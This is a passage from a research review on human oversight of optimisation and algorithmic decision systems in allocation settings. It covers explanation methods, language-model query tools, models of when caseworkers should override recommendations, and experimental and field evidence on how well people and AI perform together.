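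The method was tested on 159 knapsack problems, each of which asks for the cheapest set of items that reaches a required weight. In the 125 cases that could be compared, the median size of the change was 37 with the approximate methods and 36 with the exact method, and the approximate methods took a median of 21 seconds instead of 989. Only the exact method found an answer in another 13 cases, and only the approximate methods did in 2.

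In a second test, which involved choosing facilities to open for 50 customers, the researchers looked for changes in demand and capacity that would open or close a randomly chosen facility. They found such changes in 82 of 100 cases. They knew of no other method that could handle these problems, so they could not tell how close these changes were to the smallest possible ones. Their method found much smaller changes than a standard decision tree for closing a facility, but for opening one the standard tree did slightly better and was much faster. The new method also cannot prove that no suitable change exists, so an operator who gets no answer does not know whether to keep looking.

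### Rules that explain themselves

An organisation can instead choose a rule that people can follow from the start. Goerigk and colleagues mention small decision trees that assign each situation to a ready-made solution, and simple formulas that use only a few facts. They warn that such simplifications can produce worse solutions than an unrestricted solver.

The rule determines how much worse the plan is. If the households choose towns in the order A, B, C, the total is 120, which is 11 per cent below the best. If the household with the most to lose from missing its favourite town chooses first, the order is B, A, C, because B would lose 25 points, A 10 and C 5. The total is then 135. The organisation could tell A that B chose first because B had more to lose, which is easier to follow than a table of shadow prices. This rule finds the best plan here, but it is not guaranteed to do so in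 other cases. An organisation can measure the loss by running both the rule and the solver on its past cases, then decide whether the simpler explanation is worth the loss.

### Questions in ordinary words

Few operators can add a constraint to a model themselves. *OptiChat* (Chen, Constante-Flores and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses a language model, GPT-4, to do it for them. An expert first supplies a working optimisation model. The system classifies each question a user asks, then either calls a function that the researchers wrote in advance or writes new code. A solver does the calculation and the language model puts the result into words. In one example, a user asks why the plan includes neither a steam boiler nor a furnace. The system adds a constraint requiring at least one of them, solves the model again and replies that the cost would rise from $0.673 million to $1.329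 million. It could answer a question about A and X in the same way.

Supply-chain planners have similar tools. *Large Language Models for Supply Chain Decisions* (2025) describes a system that adds earlier questions and their code to each new question as examples for the language model to imitate. *Small Language Models for Application Interactions* (2024) describes an earlier system that handled about fifty types of task and first checked whether a question was within its range. *ORPilot* (2026) proposes storing a checked copy of the optimisation model. If a planner only wanted to change the data, the software could then solve the stored model again without calling the language model, which would remove one source of error.

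Chen and colleagues tested OptiChat on their own set of questions about optimisation models from several fields. They describe its answers as accurate, and found that it was faster and more accurate with the ready-made functions than with code generation alone.

Language models make more errors when they have to write the whole optimisation model. In *Right Answers, Costly Models* (2026), 11 general-purpose language models each attempted 561 such tasks, and 69.1 per cent of attempts gave the correct value. Answering a planner's question usually takes only a small change to a working optimisation model, so the error rate in these tests probably overstates the risk for tools like OptiChat. Newer language models may also do better.

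The same tests revealed errors that an operator could easily miss. The solver reported an optimal solution for 478 of the models that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote, but only 442 had the correct value. GPT-5.5 had fewer optimal results (470) but more correct ones (447). "Optimal" means only that the solver found the best answer to the problem in the code, which may not be the problem that the user described. This is another reason for the software to state in plain words how it has interpreted a request.

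### What developers say people want

The 15 developers Lawless and colleagues interviewed relied heavily on examples. One said that showing people a proposed solution was the best way to get them to think critically about whether it would work for them. Developers showed sample timetables to school administrators and technical drawings to engineers. They also used small cases, because large ones could feel like a black box even to their builders.

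Developers also wanted a quick way to see how changing one quantity would affect another. Of the methods described above, solving the problem again comes closest. Several developers stressed conversation as much as software, and one said that stakeholders who are left behind have "zero trust in the model". Another worried that people without training in optimisation would use automated tools, get a wrong answer and not know it. Lawless and colleagues recommend that tools display their assumptions and uncertainty, so that users do not trust polished output more than they should.

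The researchers did not interview the managers and staff who receive the plans, so their account of what those people want is second-hand. They also did not test whether explanations lead operators to better decisions, which would require an experiment.

### When the model is wrong

An explanation can describe a model accurately even when the model is wrong. The statement that sending A to X would lose 15 points is calculated exactly from nine predicted chances of work. But if six of those predictions were each wrong by a little more than 2.5 points in the recommended plan's favour, a plan with A in X would actually be best. Counterfactual explanations can therefore show how large the errors would have to be to change the result. To find out whether the predictions contain such errors, the organisation has to compare them with what happened to earlier families.

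The choice of model also needs its own justification. Goerigk and colleagues point out that people can model the same real problem with different objectives, constraints and estimates, and get different optimal solutions. They warn that the word "optimal" can make a decision seem better explained than it is.

Kurtz and colleagues describe how Boston's public schools used optimisation to plan bus routes and school start times. The proposal would have saved $12 million a year and cut the share of high school students starting before 8 a.m. from 74 to 6 per cent. It would also have changed the start times of 85 per cent of schools, with a median change of one hour. Some school communities objected strongly, and the city dropped the plan. A school could have learned from an explanation how much more the buses would cost if it kept its old hours, but not whether the saving was worth the disruption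 to families.

Netherlands Railways had more success with a new timetable in 2006. Employees objected to the first schedules because every working day was much the same. The planners added variety to the model's aims and explained the new schedules better, and the employees then accepted them.

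## When an override can improve an outcome, in theory

An override improves an outcome when the operator's choice serves the purpose of the allocation better than the recommended one. The operator may have information the system lacks, as HIAS staff did in early 2017 when they knew that refugee admissions were about to fall. The operator may also spot a wrong input, such as an income record that is two years out of date. Or the system's objective may leave out part of the policy's purpose, such as keeping relatives close together.

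Operators also make harmful overrides. Their judgement is noisy, so the same caseworker may decide the same case differently on different days. It may also be biased, consistently favouring or disfavouring some group. Different caseworkers may also have inconsistent aims. If one favours families with children and another favours whoever has waited longest, each aim may be defensible, but a family's result depends on which caseworker handles its file.

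Whether the good overrides outweigh the bad ones depends partly on how often the system is wrong. Suppose an operator corrects 80 per cent of wrong recommendations but also overrides 10 per cent of the right ones.

| In 100 cases | Weaker system | Better system |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 20 | 10 |
| Wrong recommendations the operator corrects | 16 | 8 |
| Right recommendations the operator spoils | 8 | 9 |
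| Effect of the operator | 8 fewer errors | 1 more error |

The operator is equally skilled in both columns. In general, write e for the share of recommendations that are wrong, h for the share of those that the operator corrects and f for the share of right recommendations that the operator overrides. If a correction gains G on average and a spoiled recommendation loses L, overrides help on average when

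e · h · G > (1 − e) · f · L.

As e falls, the operator has to be more selective (a lower f) to stay useful. In practice, h and f would probably change too, since the errors that remain in a better system may be easier or harder for a person to notice.

### Need and benefit

A recommendation can only be judged "wrong" against some aim, and two common aims conflict. Many risk scores and priority lists rank people by need, meaning how badly things are likely to go without help. An organisation could instead rank them by benefit, meaning how much difference help would make. Suppose two households, D and E, are competing for one place in a housing programme.

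| Household | Chance of homelessness without the place | With the place | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 80% | 75% | 5 points |
| E | 50% | 20% | 30 points |

A risk score puts D first, but E would benefit six times as much from the place. Ranking by risk maximises total benefit only if the people at highest risk also gain the most. Here they don't, so an operator who gives the place to E prevents more homelessness.

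There is still a case for giving D the place, because D is worse off and many people think help matters more the worse off someone is. On that view, D should get the place if a point of risk removed from D counts more than six times as much as a point removed from E. Someone might also hold that the household in greatest need has the strongest claim, however little the place would achieve. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) accepts that there can be strong moral reasons to give priority by risk, and adds the practical reason that benefit is much harder to estimate. Records from before a programme began can show how people fared without help, but not how they would have fared with it, so the 30 points for E may be little more than a guess.

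Sharma and Wilder (2024), in *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, compared people's risk with their estimated gain from treatment in five randomised trials. The trials covered grants to very poor families in India, job training, small school classes, acupuncture for headaches and a liquorice solution for sore throats after surgery. In most of them, people at higher risk gained somewhat more on average, but the estimates were very uncertain, and estimated gains varied widely among people at the same level of risk. In the job-training trial, the estimated gain was about the same at every level of risk.

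Ranking by predicted benefit clearly beat ranking by risk only in the trial of small classes. In most of the others, the data were too limited to predict who would gain. A simulation of much better predictions let the ranking use people's actual outcomes, which no real organisation could do. In that simulation, ranking by benefit won in all five trials. Where it won, a policymaker would usually have to weight someone at the 75th percentile of risk at least 4.5 times as heavily as someone at the 25th to prefer ranking by risk.

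Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2025) similarly found, in *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation*, that choosing recipients of a charity's cash transfers in Kenya by deprivation alone was unattractive unless the planner had extremely redistributive preferences. A Swedish study, described later, examines need versus benefit in officials' actual decisions.

Given these results, operators could still improve on a risk ranking, but only if they can tell who would benefit. If a statistical model with trial data often can't tell, a caseworker needs to know something that the data do not contain.

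### A limited number of overrides

Even if a caseworker can tell when an override would improve an outcome, overrides may be scarce, because each one takes up a housing place or tries a supervisor's patience. In *Budgeting Discretion*, Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026) ask when a caseworker who has K overrides for T periods should use them.

In each period, two households arrive and one of them can have a place. By default, a priority rule chooses the needier household, but the caseworker can override it and choose the other. The gain from an override, g, is how much more the other household would benefit than the needier one. If the needier household would benefit at least as much, there is nothing to gain. The goal in the model is total welfare, so need counts only in the default rule.

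Let V(n,k) be the highest total welfare the caseworker can expect with n periods and k overrides left. Let m be the average welfare per period under the default and p the chance that the needier household also benefits most. Then

V(n,k) = m + p · V(n−1,k) + (1−p) · E[max{V(n−1,k), g + V(n−1,k−1)}],

where E means the average over the possible gains when the less needy household would benefit more. The caseworker always collects m. With probability p the default is best and no override is spent. Otherwise the caseworker compares keeping all k overrides for later with taking g now and going on with k − 1. Overriding is therefore right when

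g ≥ V(n−1,k) − V(n−1,k−1).

The right-hand side is the value of having one more override for the remaining periods. This value falls as fewer periods remain, and in the last period any gain justifies using an override.

Suppose a caseworker has one override to use in either of two periods. The benefit to each household follows an exponential distribution with mean s, so small benefits are common and large ones are rare. If need is unrelated to benefit, the probability p that an override produces a gain is one half. When there is a gain, it averages s, so an override saved for period two is worth 0.5s on average. The caseworker should override in period one only if the gain is at least 0.5s.

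The chance of that is 0.5 · e^(−0.5), or about 30 per cent, and the average gain is then 1.5s, so these cases contribute 0.455s. In the other 70 per cent of cases, the caseworker carries forward an override worth 0.5s, which adds 0.348s. The total is about 0.80s. Other rules do worse unless the caseworker has foresight or more overrides.

| Rule | Expected gain over the default |
|---|---|
| Always save the override for period two | 0.50s |
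| Override at the first chance of any gain | 0.75s |
| Override in period one only if the gain is at least 0.5s | 0.80s |
| Know both gains in advance and take the larger | 0.875s |
| No limit on overrides | 1.00s |

Waiting for a good enough case adds only 0.05s to the value of overriding at the first chance, so most of the value comes from having an override at all. The households chosen by default would gain a total of 2s over the two periods, so an extra 0.80s is a 40 per cent improvement. This large improvement depends on the assumption that the caseworker sees every gain exactly.

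The main theorem concerns how often a caseworker should override. The best rate depends on the shape of the distribution of benefits, not on their size. Multiplying every benefit by a hundred also multiplies the gain from an override and the value of saving one for later by a hundred, so the choice between them stays the same. Adding a fixed amount to every household's benefit doesn't change the choice either, because only the differences between households matter.

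The shape of the distribution of benefits matters mainly because it determines how common extreme cases are. With an exponential distribution, the caseworker should override in period one about 30 per cent of the time. In one of the researchers' simulations, which used a lognormal distribution with a few very large benefits, this fell to 20 per cent because it is better to save overrides for rare cases, such as a household in immediate danger. With 20 periods and 5 overrides, most overrides came towards the end under a heavy-tailed distribution but were spread almost evenly under a thin-tailed one.

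The override rate is therefore a poor measure of how much good overrides do. Two offices could each override 30 per cent of the time, yet one could gain a hundred times as much from doing so as the other.

### Homeless services in St Louis

Pokharel and colleagues compared the model with records from homeless services in St Louis between 2008 and 2014. Caseworkers there placed households in emergency shelters or in transitional housing, which is scarcer and offers more support. They had no scoring tool or software recommendation, so the researchers reconstructed a default by fitting short decision trees to 34 facts about each household. They counted a placement as an override if it differed from the trees' prediction. By this measure, caseworkers overrode the default in about 21 per cent of placements.

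Overrides varied with the number of free places. When departures from transitional housing in the previous week were higher by a typical amount (4.4 households), the odds that caseworkers would move someone down from transitional housing to a shelter were 19 per cent lower. The odds of moving someone up were 10 per cent higher, although that result could easily be due to chance. Departures from shelters had the opposite associations. The model predicts roughly this pattern because it assumes that free places reduce the downside of an override, but a simpler explanation is that people use places when they are free.

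Caseworkers also overrode more on Mondays than on other weekdays, and more in October, when the federal fiscal year starts, than in most later months. The researchers connect this early use of overrides with thin-tailed gains, but the connection looks weak even within their model. In the two-period examples, only a distribution in which nearly all households benefit equally produced more overrides in the first period than in the second, and then only slightly more.

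They call these results descriptive, partly because nobody observed the gains from overrides or recorded a budget. Some apparent overrides may also be mistakes by the trees. Households that wait over a weekend may arrive in worse shape, so Monday's cases may call for more departures from routine. The researchers tested whether the association between overrides and remaining places strengthened over the fiscal year, as it might under budget rationing, and found no evidence that it did.

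The records suggest that caseworkers favored households that would benefit more over households in greater need. Households moved up to transitional housing had larger estimated gains from the move than randomly chosen households with the same default, and were less vulnerable. These overrides probably raised total benefit but passed over more vulnerable people, so whether they were good depends on the aim.

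### When advice makes disagreement feel risky

*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) drops the assumption made so far that the recommendation has no effect on what the operator wants. In its model, the operator sees a recommendation based on a risk assessment, then chooses between a safe and a risky action, such as jailing or releasing a defendant. The operator wants to avoid errors, especially those made against the advice.

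Suppose jailing someone who would have behaved well causes a loss of 1, and releasing someone who then offends causes a loss of 3. The judge should release a defendant whose chance of offending is at most 1/(1 + 3), or 25 per cent. Now suppose the software recommends jail, and the judge expects to suffer an extra loss of 4 if a release against that advice goes wrong. The limit becomes 1/(1 + 3 + 4), or 12.5 per cent. The judge will then jail defendants whose chance of offending the judge puts between 12.5 and 25 per cent after considering the advice, even though they should go free.

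This differs from automation bias, since the judge may have checked the advice carefully and concluded that it is wrong. The fear can also be reasonable. A doctor who skips a recommended test and misses a disease may face a lawsuit, while a doctor who orders an unnecessary test rarely does. A judge who jails someone needlessly may never face criticism, because the mistake stays hidden. Loss aversion can have the same effect. If people compare their results with what the advice would have brought, they may weigh a loss from overriding it twice as heavily as an equal gain.

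McLaughlin and Spiess prove that if an operator otherwise shares the designer's aims, a stronger fear of contradicting the software makes the operator follow its advice more often and never improves decisions, because the operator's private information goes unused. If the software knows much less than the operator and the fear is strong, any advice can be worse than none.

If operators are afraid to depart from a recommendation to jail, the software should generally recommend jail less often than it otherwise would. It can also give no recommendation when it is unsure, which leaves the operator free to use information the software lacks. The same may apply to a numerical risk score, because a judge can read a high score as advice to jail. Hiding scores near the middle discards some information, but these scores are the least informative about which action is right. If operators are not afraid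 to disagree, hiding a score that they read correctly can only make decisions worse. An organisation should therefore find out whether its staff are afraid to disagree before it withholds scores.

Fear is only one reason why operators respond to advice in unexpected ways. In *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) allow the operator to have different aims and unknown reasons for following or ignoring advice. In their model, a recommendation changes the result only if the operator follows it and would have chosen differently without it. A good designer therefore concentrates advice on cases that operators would otherwise get wrong, and needs records of their unaided mistakes to find those cases. Those records are incomplete because of the selective labels problem. For example, a company never sees the work of an applicant its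 manager turned down.

### Uncertain gains, linked cases and different aims

Real caseworkers do not see gains exactly. Suppose the caseworker's impression of the difference between the households in the two-period example is exactly right half the time and is otherwise pure noise that looks just the same. An apparent gain of g is then worth only 0.5g on average. A saved override is also worth half as much, so the best rule is still to override in period one when the apparent gain is at least 0.5s. The caseworker still overrides about 30 per cent of the time but achieves 0.40s instead of 0.80s, so a manager could not distinguish the two caseworkers by their override rates alone.

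If the impressions were all noise, the overrides would achieve nothing on average, and the needier households would have lost their places for no reason. The overrides would also take up the caseworker's time, which a later section covers.

The model also treats periods as independent. If a wave of evictions brings several desperate households within a few days, a large gain today suggests that more will follow, and the caseworker should hold out for a better case than the formula suggests. An optimisation system also links cases in the same batch, so the gain from an override should be measured after every displaced household has moved. An operator who knows one family well may not know anything about the families the override would displace.

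Shared aims matter most when deciding whether to keep the operator. If the operator has the same aims as the designer, judges probabilities correctly and knows how to interpret the advice, then the operator with advice cannot do worse on average than the software alone. This holds even if the operator is afraid to disagree and so counts an extra loss for departing from the advice. The operator can always follow the advice without that extra loss, and will depart from it only when departing looks better even with the extra loss included. Departures must therefore lower the real expected loss as well.

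In practice, as McLaughlin and Spiess note, people with algorithmic advice often make worse decisions than the algorithm would alone. They cite a review of 53 studies that measured the person, the algorithm and the two together. The person with advice did best in only 16 of them. At least one of the assumptions must therefore often fail. People may misjudge probabilities, misread the advice or pursue a different goal.

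Fear of having to justify an override can improve or worsen decisions, depending on what the decision-maker wants. A hiring manager who prefers applicants with friends at the company may hire better people if the manager has to explain rejected recommendations to a superior. The same pressure would stop a conscientious manager from acting on something important that came up in an interview.

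## Laboratory and online experiments

Experiments can measure the two rates the theory depends on: how often people correct wrong recommendations and how often they override right ones. The researchers know the right answer in every case, so the selective labels problem does not arise. They also assign participants at random to different versions of a system, so they can tell what caused a difference in results. But most participants are students or online workers who have no professional knowledge of the cases and no backlog, and no one loses a home if they make a mistake.

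### Leaving part of a matching problem to a person

Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues ran the experiment closest to a real allocation problem. To test deferral, they had software called CoMatch and online participants share the booking of 20 fictional patients into 10 half-day slots, from Monday morning to Friday afternoon. Each slot had room for two patients, and the aim was for as many patients as possible to turn up.

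CoMatch's calculation is much like the one HIAS used for refugee families. It maximises the sum of the predicted chances of attendance across its bookings, with at most one slot per patient and two patients per slot. Unlike the HIAS calculation, it defers b patients and books only the other 20 − b.

If the program stops early, it can rule out the best plan. In the example of three households and three towns, suppose the program places one household and defers the other two. It puts A in X, because 60 is the highest single figure in the table. Whoever places B and C can then reach a total of at most 120, while the best plan reaches 135. If the program places two households instead, it puts A in Y and B in X, and the best plan is still possible.

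The program books the patients with the highest predicted chances, even if those predictions are poor, and may defer a patient whose middling chance it has estimated accurately. The researchers suggest that future systems should work out which cases to defer as well as how many.

CoMatch learns the best value of b by trial and error, using a method called UCB1. For each possible value, it takes the average result so far and adds a bonus of

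√(2 log T / n(b)),

where T is the planned number of batches and n(b) is the number of batches that have already used that value. It then uses the value with the highest sum for the next batch. The bonus is large for values it has rarely tried, so each of them gets a chance, and it shrinks as results come in. The method compares the results of whole batches, so it never needs to know how a patient would have done in a different slot. In a real service, however, it would have to try some bad values on real patients before it found a good one.

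The possible values include deferring nobody and deferring everybody, so the best value does at least as well on average as either the software or the person alone. However, there may be no value in between that does better than both.

The researchers had 800 participants complete 6,400 tasks. In each task, a participant had two minutes to book between 5 and 20 patients. A grid showed each patient's chance of attending each slot as a shade of green, and a running score showed how good the current bookings were. Participants did not see the patients the software had already booked, so they never had to decide whether to trust it. The researchers then ran the learning method on the recorded results.

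Participants saw each patient's true chance of attending, while the software had only the average for patients of the same type. One type had an average chance of 40 per cent on Monday morning. Most of these patients were either very likely or very unlikely to attend then, but the software could not distinguish between the two groups.

With this advantage, the participants alone did better on average than the software alone. Deferring 18 of the 20 patients to the participants still worked best, apparently because 20 were too many to book in two minutes. Participants left more patients unbooked when they had more to book, and the researchers gave those patients random slots. Participants who finished every task came close to the best possible result even with all 20 patients, so the software seems to have helped mainly by leaving participants fewer patients to book.

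The number of patients to defer depended on the participant's skill and, for the weakest group, also on what happened to the patients they did not have time to assess.

| Participants | Best number to defer if unbooked patients get random slots | If unbooked patients get no slot |
|---|---|---|
| Most skilled 40 per cent | 20 | 20 |
| Middle 20 per cent | 15 | 15 |
| Least skilled 40 per cent | 18 | 10 |

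With random slots, the least skilled group working alone did slightly better than the software, but without them the group did substantially worse than the software. The figure of 18 for this group means little because its results were poor whenever it had more than 10 patients to book.

The researchers also chose the best values from the same data they used to measure the results, which tends to make the chosen value look better than it is. The participants' extra information came as a neat grid of numbers. An organisation with such a grid could enter it into the software, which would find the best plan almost instantly, but operators' private information is rarely so tidy. CoMatch therefore makes a good case for deferral where the operator knows more than the software, but the experiment cannot show how often that happens.

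### Adding a person to an automated decision

Human oversight faces a harder test when reviewers have no information beyond what the system has. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, asked 292 people, mostly students at a technical university in Zurich, to predict how American high school students had ranked in a maths test. Participants saw nine facts about each student, such as favourite subject and family background. They also received a recommendation, and could choose whether it came from a statistical model or from another person. The researchers told them that both sources were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average, and selected the recommendations so that the model's and the person's never differed by more than 2 percentiles.

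For 108 participants, the recommendation automatically became their prediction. The other 184 could change it first. Everyone could earn more by being accurate, but nobody learned during the experiment how well they were doing.

Participants chose the model 66 per cent of the time when they could not change its recommendation and 73 per cent of the time when they could. When they could change it, they also rated their confidence in their predictions higher, at 48 out of 100 rather than 41. However, their predictions were slightly worse, off by an average of 18.0 percentiles rather than 17.4.

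An organisation might accept this small loss if reviewers caught the worst mistakes, but these reviewers intervened less on the very inaccurate recommendations. They changed 60 per cent of those that were off by at least 26 percentiles, compared with 64 per cent of the more accurate ones. The changes they made to the very inaccurate recommendations were also smaller, averaging 9.6 percentiles compared with 11.3.

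Participants changed 63 per cent of all recommendations, so they were not simply rubber-stamping them. The result does not prove that they were careless either, because they saw the same facts as the model. Many of the model's large errors probably concerned students who did much better or worse than those facts would suggest, and nobody could have identified these students from the profile. The result therefore applies best to reviewers who read the same file the software has already processed and never speak to the affected person.

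The increase in willingness to use the model could matter more where staff would otherwise ignore a tool that is much better than they are. Letting them adjust its recommendations might then improve decisions overall, even if most of the adjustments are bad. Sele and Chugunova could not observe such a gain because they had made the alternative source equally accurate.

Advice can also make people's judgement worse. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) had people judge defendants with the help of a supposed AI system and found that its incorrect advice swayed their judgements.

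### Biased overrides of a fair system

Operators might reintroduce a bias that an organisation has removed from its software. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional made 12 simulated hiring or lending decisions, choosing between two applicants each time.

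The applicants were real people who had earlier completed two tasks. In one, they added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. In the other, they received money from a lender, saw it triple, and decided how much to give back. The human resources staff earned more if an applicant they chose had done more sums, and the bankers earned more if the applicant had returned more money.

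One group of professionals had no AI. A second group saw grades from an AI that considered age, education, income and an interview score. A third group's AI also considered gender and nationality, and it strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told the professionals whether their AI was fair or discriminatory, and the screen showed how each characteristic affected an applicant's grade.

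The professionals followed the discriminatory AI as readily as the fair one. Without AI, they had tended to favour women over men and Germans over Italians. With the fair AI, they no longer favoured women but still favoured Germans. With the discriminatory AI, they favoured men and discriminated against Italians. Human review therefore did not filter out the software's bias, even though the researchers had warned the reviewers about it.

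The researchers had also asked the professionals in advance which applicants they preferred. Professionals who preferred men, for example, were more likely to choose men, and this link was about as strong with the fair AI as with the discriminatory AI or no AI. Biased overrides therefore did not cancel the fair AI's average effect on gender, but an applicant's chances still depended on the prejudices of whoever handled the application.

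The professionals did not follow either AI closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. They earned no more with AI than without it, although most would have earned significantly more by always following it. The AI's advantage may be exaggerated, because it had learned from the results of the same pool of applicants. The professionals' experience may also have helped little, because employers rarely hire people for how fast they add up numbers.

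In later interviews and workshops, 13 of the professionals discussed how they made such decisions. They put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and wanted better guidance on when to override an AI. This suggests that an organisation cannot rely on individual reviewers to resist a bias that appears to serve the organisation's goals.

### When combinations won

The results of any single experiment depend heavily on the task and on how good the researchers make the software. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, the person received the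 AI's input and made the final decision, as most operators of allocation systems do.

The average combines two opposite results. When people alone did better than the AI alone, the combination outperformed both, beating people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI alone did better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 standard deviations. The researchers illustrate this with two tasks from one study that used the same screen design and equally accurate AI.

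| Share of correct answers | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

They suggest this is because people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI. People who are bad at spotting fake reviews cannot easily tell which of the AI's answers are wrong. If so, adding a human reviewer helps least where the software is much better than the staff, which is also where an organisation has most reason to use the software.

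The type of task mattered too. When people had to choose from a fixed set of options, as they do in most allocation decisions, the combination did 0.27 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. When they had to create something, such as a text or an image, it did 0.19 standard deviations better, although this gain could be due to chance.

These averages are a poor guide to any particular system, because chance differences in who took part explain almost none of the variation between results. The comparison may also exaggerate the loss, because whichever of the two scored higher in an experiment may have done so partly by chance.

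The findings are also ageing. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes that the experiments mostly used systems that sort cases into categories and predate the most advanced language models. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), the experiments from 2022 and 2023 on their own showed no overall gain or loss. But Vaccaro and colleagues found a loss again in their October 2026 analysis of generative AI. It was 0.35 standard deviations across all 54 experiments and 0.20 without the 8 most unusual ones.

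Both analyses offer some support for dividing the work instead of having a person check all of it. Only three of the older experiments gave people and AI separate parts of a task in advance. On average, the combination outperformed the better of the two alone by 0.22 standard deviations, but with so few results this could easily be chance. In the newer experiments, some division of labour was associated with better results, compared both with people alone and with the better of the two. The researchers treat this as a hypothesis, because the experiments that divided the work may also have differed in other ways. CoMatch is one of the few direct tests of the idea in allocation.

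Professional knowledge might help reviewers do better than these averages, and child protection workers did achieve complementarity in a trial described in the next section. However, *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues (2023) in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' average performance. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own readings, although both came partly from the same X-ray.

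### Do explanations help people reject wrong advice?

Experiments from 2020 to 2023 gave little support to the hope that people will notice bad reasoning when software explains its advice. Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together, and suggested that researchers focus on other questions.

In the newer experiments with generative AI, explanations were associated with a larger improvement over people working alone. People may have judged the advice better, or they may simply have accepted more of it, which improves results when the advice is usually right.

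*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (November 2026) reports an experiment in which some participants received advice with an explanation in ordinary language and others received the advice alone. Explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9 to 74.6 per cent. Rejection of wrong advice went from 40.0 to 37.7 per cent, a change that could easily be due to chance. The experiment provided no evidence that explanations helped people tell correct advice from wrong advice.

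Suppose these rates held for 100 recommendations, of which 80 were right, and that everyone who rejected wrong advice then found the right answer.

| In 100 cases | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 56 | 60 |
| Wrong recommendations corrected | 8 | 7.5 |
| Right decisions in total | 64 | 67.5 |

The explanations would improve the reviewer's decisions, but accepting every recommendation would produce more right decisions, 80 in all. At these rates, a reviewer with explanations would improve on the software only if more than 40 per cent of its recommendations were wrong, and few organisations would keep using software with that error rate. Operators with real private information should be better at choosing which recommendations to reject, so these rates should not be applied to them directly.

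The format of an explanation can matter as much as its presence. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants made a choice, saw the AI's suggestion and could then switch. When the AI was wrong and its explanation was in text, participants with no experience of AI switched to its answer 73.3 per cent of the time. Those with experience of AI switched 36.9 per cent of the time with text but 59.0 per cent with bar charts. An organisation that tested its explanations only on its own developers could therefore choose a format that misleads its caseworkers.

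People sometimes catch an AI's mistake by noticing flaws in its explanation, but they have no such clue when a wrong answer comes with a fluent explanation. Participants in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) said they took logical fallacies in an explanation as a sign that the AI's decision was unreliable. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) mentions earlier research in which people were more likely to question an AI when its visual and written explanations conflicted, but were doubly misled when both were wrong.

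Evidence may be a better check on an AI than the AI's explanations. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people who used the AI's explanations more said they relied on it more, while those who used the underlying evidence more said they relied on it less. These links were fairly weak and do not show which came first, since people who already distrust an AI may be more likely to check the evidence.

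None of these experiments included an explanation of a joint plan. An operator who doubts the predictions behind such a plan might find it useful to know, for example, how many similar families a town has received and how many of them found work.

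## Randomised trials in working organisations

Trials with real staff avoid the artificial conditions of laboratory experiments, but they bring back the selective labels problem. The question a trial can answer also depends on what the researchers randomise. Public agencies have let researchers randomise whether staff see the software's output, which tests whether the output helps them. In trials at companies, researchers have randomised whether an employee's override takes effect, to test whether overrides improve on the software's decisions.

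### Choosing which children to investigate

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports a trial in one of Colorado's largest counties. School staff, police officers, doctors and others there call a hotline when they suspect that someone is abusing or neglecting a child. On the next weekday morning, a team of about five social workers discusses the report, and all of them must agree on whether to send an investigator. Teams send one for about 30 per cent of reports. Many of the families who are not investigated never learn that anyone reported them.

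The software in the trial gives each child a risk score from 1 to 20 according to the chance that the agency will place the child in foster care within two years. That chance is below 0.5 per cent for a score of 1, 14 per cent for a score of 15 and 48 per cent for a score of 20. The software sets no threshold and makes no recommendation, so strictly speaking the workers have nothing to override.

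A statistical model calculates the score mainly from the household's past dealings with child protection. It does not use race. It also does not use the new allegation, because the text of incoming reports never reaches the state servers that run the model, so the workers always have important information that the model lacks. They could already look up nearly everything the model uses, but the score saved them from piecing it together.

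For 17 months from November 2020, a random draw for each household decided whether teams could see its children's scores. A household that was reported again kept its assignment. The final sample had 4,681 children, and teams recorded the score in at least 73 per cent of cases where they could see it.

Grimon and Mills used statewide hospital records to measure harm independently of the agency's own decisions. They counted six kinds of visit that earlier research had linked to maltreatment, starting 30 days after the report. They also combined the six into a harm index that weights each kind equally. In the table below, the p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the score had no effect.

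| Outcome | Without the score | Change with the score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm index | 0 | −0.05 standard deviations | 0.046 |
| Injury visits per child | 0.166 | −21% | 0.068 |
| High-priority visits per child | 0.543 | −13% | 0.112 |
| Visits related to drugs or alcohol | 0.079 | −44% | 0.063 |
| Avoidable emergency visits | 0.137 | −12% | 0.335 |
| Visits for assault or self-harm | 0.015 | −34% | 0.142 |
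| Visits with a maltreatment diagnosis | 0.012 | −16% | 0.585 |
| Share of children in the worst 1 per cent for harm | 1.5% | −60% | 0.004 |

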